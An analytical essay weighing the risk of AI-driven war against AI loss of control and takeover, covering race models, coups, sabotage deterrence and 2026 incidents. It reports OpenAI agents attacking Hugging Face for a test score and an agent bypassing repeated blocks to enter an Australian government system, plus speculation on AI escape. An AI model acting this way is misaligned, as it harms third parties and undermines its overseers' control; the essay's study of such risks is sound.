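With a 20 per cent chance of war, that gives a risk between about 0.01 and 0.54 per cent. The risk from takeover is more than 30 times as large as the low end, and about equal to the high end. Even that equality overstates the relative risk from war, because 80,000 Hours also counts catastrophes that humanity survives with its prospects badly damaged. Nearly all takeovers would count on the same basis, because people would have lost control of their future whether or not they survived. The risk from takeover would then be close to 2 per cent.

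This makes severity the best argument for the loss-of-control view. But the argument is based on comparing AI takeover only with war, and the power-shift view also includes domination. A small group of people with permanent control of the world could do comparable damage to the future without killing most of the population.

### Ruling without consent

Dictators have always needed soldiers who will fire on crowds, officials who will carry out orders and workers whose output they can tax. In August 1991, an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that automated security forces would weaken this check on power. A government whose police and army were largely machines would have less to fear from a mutiny or a protest.

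AI could also replace disobedient officials. Boaz Barak worries in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* about a data centre full of AI tax inspectors that would not leak, resign or alert anyone if the government told them to pursue its political opponents. He adds that existing laws were written to limit governments that have to rely on people, and make no provision for a system that could identify anonymous critics or watch the whole population at once. Courts and legislatures have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive, so they may struggle to keep up with the branch they are supposed to restrain.

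Workers could lose their leverage if AI did most jobs, because a strike would no longer stop production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that very fast growth could concentrate the world's wealth among fewer people. Barak is less worried about inequality by itself. He thinks voters would force a democratic government to respond if AI caused widespread economic pain, so inequality would be much more dangerous without democracy.

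A seizure of power could be sudden. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to take over a country. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, plotters might gain control of an automated army through hacking, political pressure or hidden instructions planted by insiders. They could be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the systems, or leaders already in office. A human army is harder to capture because plotters have to persuade thousands of people, any of whom could expose the plan.

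Power could also slip away gradually. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that elected leaders who expand their own powers now damage democracies more often than classic coups do. It also points out that a ruler who used AI to avoid depending on generals would still depend on the AI systems and the companies that supply them. If one company ran the models behind the police, the army and the tax office, its chief executive might have more power than the president. Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander could seize power. They could divide control of AI similarly, but this works only if no group of insiders can block every way of taking control back.

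Training AI to refuse illegal orders might help, but Barak doesn't think it would be enough. An AI system in a secret facility can't go home, read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not detect that its small task is part of a plot. He also doesn't want AI that leaks classified documents whenever it judges the public should see them, since that would give it too much independence. Armed forces, meanwhile, will want systems that rarely refuse.

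It is harder to say how long such a regime would last. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, elites quarrelled, crowds rose up or foreign armies won. AI could make an uprising much less likely to succeed, but a national dictatorship would still face quarrels over the succession and competition from abroad. A regime that controlled the whole world would be more likely to last, but it would need the decisive strategic advantage that Fearon doubts.

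### Is it worse if people take over, or machines?

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which it calls a rough research note, argues that a human dictator might be worse than a misaligned AI, contrary to what many people assume. It says that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than people because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AI for being helpful and kind and can watch it much more closely.

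As Forethought recognises, this comparison of an average AI with an average person ignores the fact that only some people and some AI systems would try to take over, and those are likely to be worse than average. In an invented example, 90 out of 100 possible AI systems have values that score +3 and the other ten score −10. Among 100 possible leaders, 90 score +1 and ten score −4. The average AI scores 1.7 and the average leader only 0.5. But if only the ten worst in each group would seize power, an AI that did so would score −10 and a human −4. This effect matters more when we are more uncertain about what AI will value.

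Forethought replies that developers might partly succeed in teaching an AI good values but fail to teach it to accept correction. The AI could then seize power but still care about people. Forethought also argues that the people most likely to seize absolute power may be unusually self-obsessed, vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might ignore people, whereas a sadist would want them to suffer. Forethought leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but it acknowledges that future models may learn mostly from automated tests of whether they complete tasks, which would reward productivity more than kindness.

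Several replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong argue that AI takeover would be worse. One commenter argues that AI is much more likely to cause extinction, because hardly any competent person wants to wipe out humanity, while many of the goals a misaligned AI might have would lead to it. Most of what people want beyond food and safety also involves other people, so even a dictator who enjoys being feared needs others alive. As long as people survive, a bad regime might also fall or improve.

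Another commenter doubts that the behavior of past tyrants is very reassuring, because they all needed allies. Hitler spared his inner circle partly because he couldn't rule without it. A dictator with obedient machines might replace nearly everyone, including friends, with AI companions that were funnier and more loyal. The other commenter answers that most people would still want human company. No ruler has ever been able to replace people this way, so we can't tell from history who is right.

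The behaviour of today's models gives some support to Forethought's side, but less than it did when the note appeared. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned from the kind of task-based training identified as a concern in the note, and they put a test score ahead of other people's property, but they also showed traces of restraint. The case for fearing AI takeover more is stronger when the concern is extinction, since people have clearer reasons than machines to keep other people alive. But the worst suffering that survivors might endure could well be greater under a cruel human ruler.

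The debate can affect what people choose to work on. If human takeover would be as bad as AI takeover, alignment research has less value in a world where a tyrant would control the aligned AI. But one commenter points out that alignment work mostly matters in borderline cases, where developers narrowly succeed or narrowly fail. An AI that developers nearly managed to align would probably keep some human values, so the outcomes of narrow success and narrow failure may differ less than a comparison of typical futures suggests.

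### Where to put the effort

Holden Karnofsky puts misalignment first but takes many other problems seriously. *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on his blog Cold Takes, also discusses how people first use advanced AI, what rights digital minds should have, which laws might become permanent and whether progress should slow down. It treats power imbalances as very important, since very fast progress could turn a small lead into a huge one, but Karnofsky fears that people generally overrate this concern compared with misalignment.

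He expects AI to be misaligned unless people take special measures to prevent it, and most of the other issues would stop mattering if AI defeated humanity. He also has hope that this can be avoided, because he thinks the odds improve as more people understand the danger.

Uncertainty about who should hold power also affects the comparison. Karnofsky is confident that it would be bad for AI to defeat humanity. He also thinks it would be good for wise people to make the key decisions, but he finds it hard to tell who they are. Rival companies each say they must build powerful AI before the other does. People enjoy helping the good side win, and are too quick to decide which side that is. Their efforts can also backfire. Persuading American officials that they must win the AI race may make them less careful and prompt other governments to start their own projects.

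These are good reasons to be wary of picking a winner. They are a weaker reply to the power-shift view, because Karnofsky mostly discusses who leads and says little about whether rivals would fight. Someone who fears a preventive war would agree with him about the dangers of a race. His ranking also depends partly on how neglected each danger is, which can change. Misalignment gets far more public attention now, after the warnings and incidents of 2026, than it did when he wrote.

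Among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February, 43 of 59 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over. They leaned very slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. Nearly all of that lean came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more effort.

This doesn't mean the group had come to see human takeover as the larger danger. Respondents may have thought misalignment already had a bigger share of the field's people and money. Before answering, some had also read memos arguing for more work on human takeover, though the organisers doubt this made much difference. It was also unclear from the question whether the total budget was fixed, and those who assumed it was had to recommend less of something.

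### A disaster without a main cause

The surveys and the expected-harm example treat war, takeover and dictatorship as separate events, but a real disaster might not fit just one of these categories. Barak, who thinks the arrival of AGI will more likely go well than badly, guesses that a bad outcome would be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures. The 2020 respondents may have had something similar in mind when they gave "something else" the highest figure.

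Each problem in a hot mess could be too small to count as a catastrophe. A public backlash, for example, could slow the construction of data centres. Companies would then reserve scarce computing power for their most profitable customers, and inequality would grow. Countries with nuclear weapons may fear that new AI defences will soon make those weapons useless, which would give them a reason to strike before the defences are ready. Barak compares the result to the First World War, a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended.

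This idea is hard to test, because almost any disaster has several causes and Barak admits that nobody can predict how a hot mess would unfold. But it does show a problem with asking which danger is more likely. In his example, one country finally attacks another, so people would count the deaths as war deaths, even though misaligned models had helped to make the rivalry worse. A forecaster who had assigned separate probabilities to war and loss of control would have to decide which one had happened.

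## How each danger feeds the other

War and loss of control are hard to forecast separately, partly because each can cause the other. Countries or companies that fear losing a race may skip precautions and release an AI they can't control. And an AI that nobody controls may do something that one government mistakes for an attack by another.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. If the level is 0.4, the AI has a 40 per cent chance of working safely and a 60 per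 cent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team without rivals would take full precautions, because it would gain nothing from speed.

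Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and that e is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2, and the weaker team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the weaker team, while letting the stronger team win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the weaker team cuts its safety.

The stronger team can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.4. To win, the weaker team would now have to cut its safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the weaker team has no reason to cut further. The stronger team wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

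When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its capability lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. For the same two teams, whose capabilities differ by 0.2, this gives the following results.

| Hostility (e) | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random from a range. The next table shows the results for a range from 0 to 1, where abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

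| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility always makes a disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 and hostility (e) is 1, the risk of disaster is then 1.3 per cent with two teams but only 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

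The more surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. This casts some doubt on Sarah Kreps's hope that a more open race would be safer, though she was mainly concerned with wars that start because governments misjudge each other. Openness about capabilities could make those wars less likely and accidents more likely.

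Nobody has measured how much a given precaution slows development, so the percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model know exactly how risky their choices are, whereas real developers disagree about the risks. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

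Hostility could also be greater than the model allows, since Armstrong and colleagues don't consider values of e above 1. An official who took the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" literally would have an e above 1. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that slogan and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### When racing pays

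Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams will compete. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would choose to race. In their model, each country can develop AI at a baseline pace, or accelerate and neglect precautions. One of them is certain to build AGI first, and it receives a benefit A while the other receives B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war between great powers.

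Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. The country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table gives the payoffs for a value of c below 20 and a value above it.

| Choices | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
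| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When the cost is 30, a country that accelerates alone drops from 60 to 50, so neither has a reason to accelerate if it expects the other to hold back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by joining in and only 10 by holding back. Fear of a race can therefore start one even when both countries know they would be better off without it.

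These payoffs assume that the two countries agree about the risk. If they disagree, one sceptical government is enough to start the race. For example, if one government puts the loss at 10 and the other at 30, the first accelerates, and the second follows because it expects the first to do so.

Holding back can still be the better choice against a rival that is certain to race, but only if two racers are more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues assume they aren't, and suggest relaxing this assumption in later work. In the example, holding back would be better if the second racer added more than 20 to the harm. In the earlier model, a leader with a competitor close behind takes fewer precautions, which is some reason to expect a second racer to add harm.

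Because countries can also change course, Abraham and colleagues add a version with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and countries get some benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. When the cost is 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country will stick to the baseline pace as long as its benefit per round is about 1.1 higher than it would be from accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be 10, so restraint is hardest to maintain when AGI seems close.

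The threat of retaliation can keep two countries at the baseline pace of development. They might agree that if either one ever accelerates, both will do so from then on. This can work if they expect to face the same choice many more times, if both do better under steady development than under mutual acceleration, and if each can detect the other's cheating.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Abraham and colleagues treat the benefit of being first and the harm from racing as separate numbers. *The Manhattan Trap* gives reasons to think that the harm grows with the benefit. If a superintelligence could defeat a superpower's military, as advocates of racing assume, then one that escaped control could defeat the military of the country that built it.

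The advantage would also have to appear quickly. If an AI's abilities grew slowly, rivals could build similar systems or intervene before the leader was too far ahead to catch or stop. But in theory, the risk of losing control is highest when growth is very rapid, and competition would push the leader to finish before it had adequate safeguards.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that to win, a country would have to avoid a war, keep control of the AI, and prevent the people who command it from ending democracy at home. If the chances of success were, hypothetically, 80, 70 and 70 per cent, the country would have about a 39 per cent chance of achieving all three. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will, as in the example with a cost of 30.

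Advocates of racing see the payoffs differently. *Against racing to AGI* represents their view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races.

The self-defeating argument works well against people who believe in a decisive advantage, because it starts from their own assumptions. It establishes that losing control would be as disastrous as losing to a rival, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that put the chance at 1 per cent could agree about the severity and still prefer to race. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want a general lead in technology, an aim that Katzke and Futerman describe as dominant in American politics and that doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

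Some people favour racing for the sake of safety. One argument is that alignment researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI would slow their research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument but oppose the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for extra safety work at the critical moment.

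The formula from Armstrong and colleagues supports Aschenbrenner's view, because under it a team with a large enough lead takes full precautions. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the American government would have to choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. China would also have to let the lead grow without starting a preventive war. A wide lead gives the leader time to be careful but the follower more reason to attack, so the race with the lowest risk of losing control may have the highest risk of war.

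### Is China racing?

In the example with a cost of 30, whether a country should race depends entirely on what it expects the other to do. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They don't see the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour don't clearly suggest a race either. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

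The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and now allows Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

A lack of public signs is only moderate evidence, because a government with a secret programme would also avoid talking about it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. But if Rendall and colleagues are right about China today, the United States could create the race it fears, because China may feel forced to compete if it hears often enough that the race has begun.

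Belief in a race can also weaken safety before any race exists. The Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Rendall and colleagues expect an actual race to do more damage. It would leave less time and money for alignment research and discourage American and Chinese researchers from working together. Governments would also become more secretive, making it harder for the public to debate the risks.

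### Smaller wars

Most writing on AI and war is about great powers, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) looks at civil wars, proxy wars and wars between or against weaker states. Such wars are common. The paper cites one count that found 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in records going back to 1946.

They describe three ways in which these wars could make loss of control more likely or more harmful. An army under pressure may start using an AI system before anyone has checked it properly, especially if safety measures make the system slower or less capable. How likely this is depends on how much the measures reduce performance, and commanders also have a strong interest in weapons that behave predictably.

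A long war can also weaken a country's institutions. A government short of capable staff might hand intelligence work, coordination and some decisions to AI, which would give a misaligned system the information and authority it needed to pursue its own aims. The risk would be much smaller, and might even reverse, if AI supported officials instead of replacing them.

Finally, war may make an AI failure harder to notice and stop. When many AI systems and human fighters interact, people may struggle to tell whether anything has gone wrong, whose system is responsible or how to intervene. Better AI monitoring could reduce some of this difficulty.

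Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study and don't try to put numbers on it. It all depends on weaker states or armed groups getting hold of highly capable AI, perhaps through models that anyone can download. In July, OpenAI ended the attack on Hugging Face by shutting down its agents, but no company could shut down a model that a militia was running on its own computers. Still, a militia would have few chips and probably an older model, so its enemies and the great powers would usually have stronger AI to use against it.

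The same wars could draw in great powers. Kempkey and colleagues note that India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. No Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers, which the researchers attribute partly to direct communication and to the hours leaders had to make decisions. AI may shorten the time leaders have to decide.

### The intrusion in Australia

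Uncontrolled AI can also cause trouble between states. On 23 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) describes this as the first known case of its kind.

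TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June and reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to Albanese, the agent was repeatedly blocked from information it was searching for and found a way around the blocks. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI told ABC News that its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia for an internal evaluation. It said they had accessed combined health statistics and internal file names but, as far as its review could find, no patient records.

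Phrases such as "hacked into Australian government servers" make the incident sound larger than the evidence supports. When Albanese spoke, investigators had found no sign of a wider break-in at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, but they were still investigating. OpenAI's review did find activity on several government websites and services. Nearly all of these details come from OpenAI and the Australian government, which both have reputations to protect.

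OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion is more troubling than the data involved. The company found the intrusion in August, during a review of misaligned behaviour by its models, but told Australian officials only on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion happened. It said it had been checking the facts. Albanese told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had taken "way too long". The company apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays and worries in Canberra too.

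The news came during a state visit to Washington by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Cory Alpert writes in *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI causing hostile acts that no politician had decided on. "For the first time" is debatable, since the attack on Hugging Face was already public. But Hugging Face is a company, and a government is more likely to suspect another government.

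### If the target had been a rival

Suppose the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. Chinese investigators would have found that somebody using an American company's computers had bypassed security and written files to an internal server. If they believed that deliberate American operations were nine times as common as accidents with AI agents, and that the evidence fitted both equally well, they should have been 90 per cent confident that the American government was responsible.

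A denial from Washington would have done little to change their minds, because the American government would deny a real operation too. It also couldn't have given the true explanation, because for at least six weeks OpenAI itself didn't know what its agent had done.

If such accidents became as common as deliberate operations, the investigators' confidence would fall to 50 per cent. Each intrusion would then be less alarming, but a state could also send in its own hackers and blame a stray agent. Its victim might come to treat every such explanation as a lie.

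Even so, an intrusion into a statistics website would be very unlikely to start a war. Governments routinely break into each other's networks to spy, and the target usually protests or does nothing. An agent entering a missile-warning system during a standoff over Taiwan would be far more dangerous, because leaders might read the intrusion as preparation for a first strike. No agent is known to have done anything like that.

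The true explanation might not reassure China even if China believed it. Chinese leaders could conclude that American companies can't control their AI and that a more capable system would threaten China as well. That would give them a motive, separate from fear of American domination, to attack American data centres. But this problem should be easier to solve by negotiation, because a country has its own reasons to keep a promise to control its AI, unlike a promise not to exploit future strength.

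A misaligned superintelligence might also exploit rivalry on purpose. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such an AI could send copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to governments that had little to lose, and offer to help them dominate the world. If one government accepted, it could undo all the others' efforts to contain the AI. The agent in Australia seems to have been trying only to obtain some statistics, and Gloor's scenario is speculation about systems far beyond today's.

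Incidents like this can also bring governments together. On the day Albanese spoke, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Alpert presents Xi's visit as an opportunity for the two countries to agree on limits. Australia is an American ally, so Albanese could settle for an angry conversation with Altman. The same intrusion could do much more harm between governments that already deeply distrusted each other.

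### Which danger gets the blame?

If a race leads a country to release an AI that it can't control, supporters of both views can claim the disaster as evidence. In the example with two teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. It would fall to zero if the teams were much less hostile. It would also fall to zero if precautions didn't slow the teams down, because both would then take all of them. Hostility and the technical problem therefore each account for all 80 points, and their shares of the blame add up to 200 per cent.

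This result assumes that full precautions remove all the danger. Suppose instead that they leave a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.2 then avoids disaster only 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 per cent of the time, so the chance of disaster is 86 per cent. Without rivalry, it would still be 30 per cent. The other 56 percentage points arise only when rivalry and the technical problem occur together.

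MIRI would say that a very large part of the danger would remain without rivalry, since it expects today's methods to fail even when developers are careful. Barak would presumably say that much less would remain. How much of the danger to blame on rivalry therefore depends on how hard it would be to align AI if nobody were in a hurry. Abraham and colleagues hope their model will help governments separate the risks of the technology from the risks of failing to cooperate, but it can't measure the first kind, because it includes no harm unless somebody accelerates.

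The power-shift argument assumes that AI stays controllable, so anyone who blames rivalry for loss of control has to revise that argument. The revised version is that human conflict is the main danger because it leads people to build AI that escapes their control. This is consistent with evidence that AI is hard to control, such as the incidents of 2026. But anyone who makes this argument has to show that most of the risk would disappear if the rivalry did.

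Anyone making the revised argument also has to specify which rivalry they mean. The teams in the model could be countries or companies in the same city. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian website during the company's own tests, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that fear of China caused either intrusion. If developers are careless because of competition between American companies, better relations between Washington and Beijing would do less to prevent loss of control than the argument implies.

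The same difficulty arises when an AI's action leads to a war that would not have happened if the AI had obeyed its developer, and perhaps would not have happened if the two governments had trusted each other. When shares of blame add up to more than 100 per cent, people could prevent the same disaster in more than one way, so someone deciding what to work on could start with whichever is easier.

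## Measures that reduce one danger and raise the other

A wide lead gives a careful developer time to test its systems, but it also gives rivals a reason to attack. Several of the best-known proposals involve a similar trade-off, so their value depends partly on which danger is greater.

### Building a lead and spending it on safety

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should get well ahead of China and use part of the lead for safety work. Dario Amodei revived the idea in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that he was alarmed because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

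By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training would continue. His plan has three parts:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
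- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two.

According to Bauschard, Amodei would let American companies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, so a nine-month lead would allow a delay of up to nine months. Export controls on chips then become part of the safety plan, because they lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the two countries were about even, almost nothing would stop either from continuing. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies' main task was to avoid wasting their advantage.

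Bauschard objects that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Amodei could reply that he wants to use up the lead, not extend it. But China would have to believe him, and the export controls are the part of his plan that affects China most directly.

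Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it will obey China. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk misalignment and fears Chinese domination if they avoid it.

A slowdown in the United States might slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The effect would probably be small at first, since Chinese companies could still copy what already existed, and grow as they caught up.

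Another objection comes from Karpf (2026), who doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself. A law would answer Karpf's objection better than a voluntary commitment, although an AI company would still have written the first draft.

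### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrent they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every country would expect this, none would try. The threat of sabotage is aimed at both dangers, since rivals have reason to fear the project whether its owner keeps control of the AI or loses it.

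Sabotage could escalate in steps, beginning with spying. A country could then bribe insiders to tamper with training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect its project by building it underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it.

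If the threat worked, it would delay superintelligence and give people more time to solve alignment. But the threat also makes attacks on a nuclear power part of normal policy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to keep such attacks from growing into a war. Governments could tell each other in advance what each step would mean, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it was building a forbidden model.

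In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, because superintelligence would emerge through many small steps.

An invented example shows how hard it would be to choose that moment. Suppose spies check on a rival 100 times, and the rival is making a dash for superintelligence in five of those cases. If the spies judge 90 per cent of cases correctly, they will on average detect 4.5 of the five dashes but also raise 9.5 false alarms, so about two thirds of their alarms will be false. Real spies might do worse. OpenAI took until 19 July to discover what its own agents had been doing, and a foreign intelligence service would have to notice dangers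 that the developer's staff had missed.

Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The two sides in the Cold War avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas this policy requires each side to be ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments the leverage to demand inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on spies alone. They also note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which makes cyberattacks harder to detect and diplomatic fallout less likely. But this also weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A government could also retaliate for suspected sabotage that was really a software fault.

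The proposal depends heavily on how willing leaders are to attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a preventive attack is unlikely, the more violent threats won't deter much. If they are wrong, the threats may deter but are also more likely to lead to war.

### Promising not to use the advantage

The United States could instead try to persuade its rivals that they have nothing to fear from its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest explore how to make an American promise of restraint believable, with the aim of overcoming the commitment problem and averting a preventive war.

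One way to make a promise credible is to attach a penalty to breaking it. A president could make a public vow, for example, and would lose face at home and abroad by breaking it. Another way is to make the promise hard or impossible to break. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules they train a model to follow, and engineers might design hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. The government could also change its rules on who may use powerful AI and how.

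Patell and Guest see two difficulties. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh everything an aggressive government could gain by dominating its rivals, and a sum of money that looks enormous today might look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Intentions can also change, since a sincere president may lose the next election or become more aggressive as domination becomes feasible.

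They reply that rivals will seldom be certain of the worst. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to end China's independence. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If they would attack at any risk above 8 per cent, the United States has to reduce the chance that it would use the advantage this way only from 40 per cent to below 32. But if they were sure that the United States was about to gain the advantage, it would have to reduce that chance to below 8 per cent. Restraint is therefore most useful early, while rivals still have doubts.

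Some Americans would object to making concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the concessions are meant to spare the United States a war, and that during the Cold War the country sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of victory.

Restraint does much less to prevent loss of control. A reassured China might feel less need to race, which would help, but American companies could go on as fast as before. A promise written into a model's rules is only as reliable as the developer's ability to make the model follow them. If Chinese leaders doubt that Americans can control their AI, evidence of good intentions won't reassure them.

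### Surviving an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. The country would make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop defences against rivals' fast-changing AI weapons, so that a rival would gain less by attacking. The idea draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller don't present the strategy as a way to win the race to AGI or to slow that race down.

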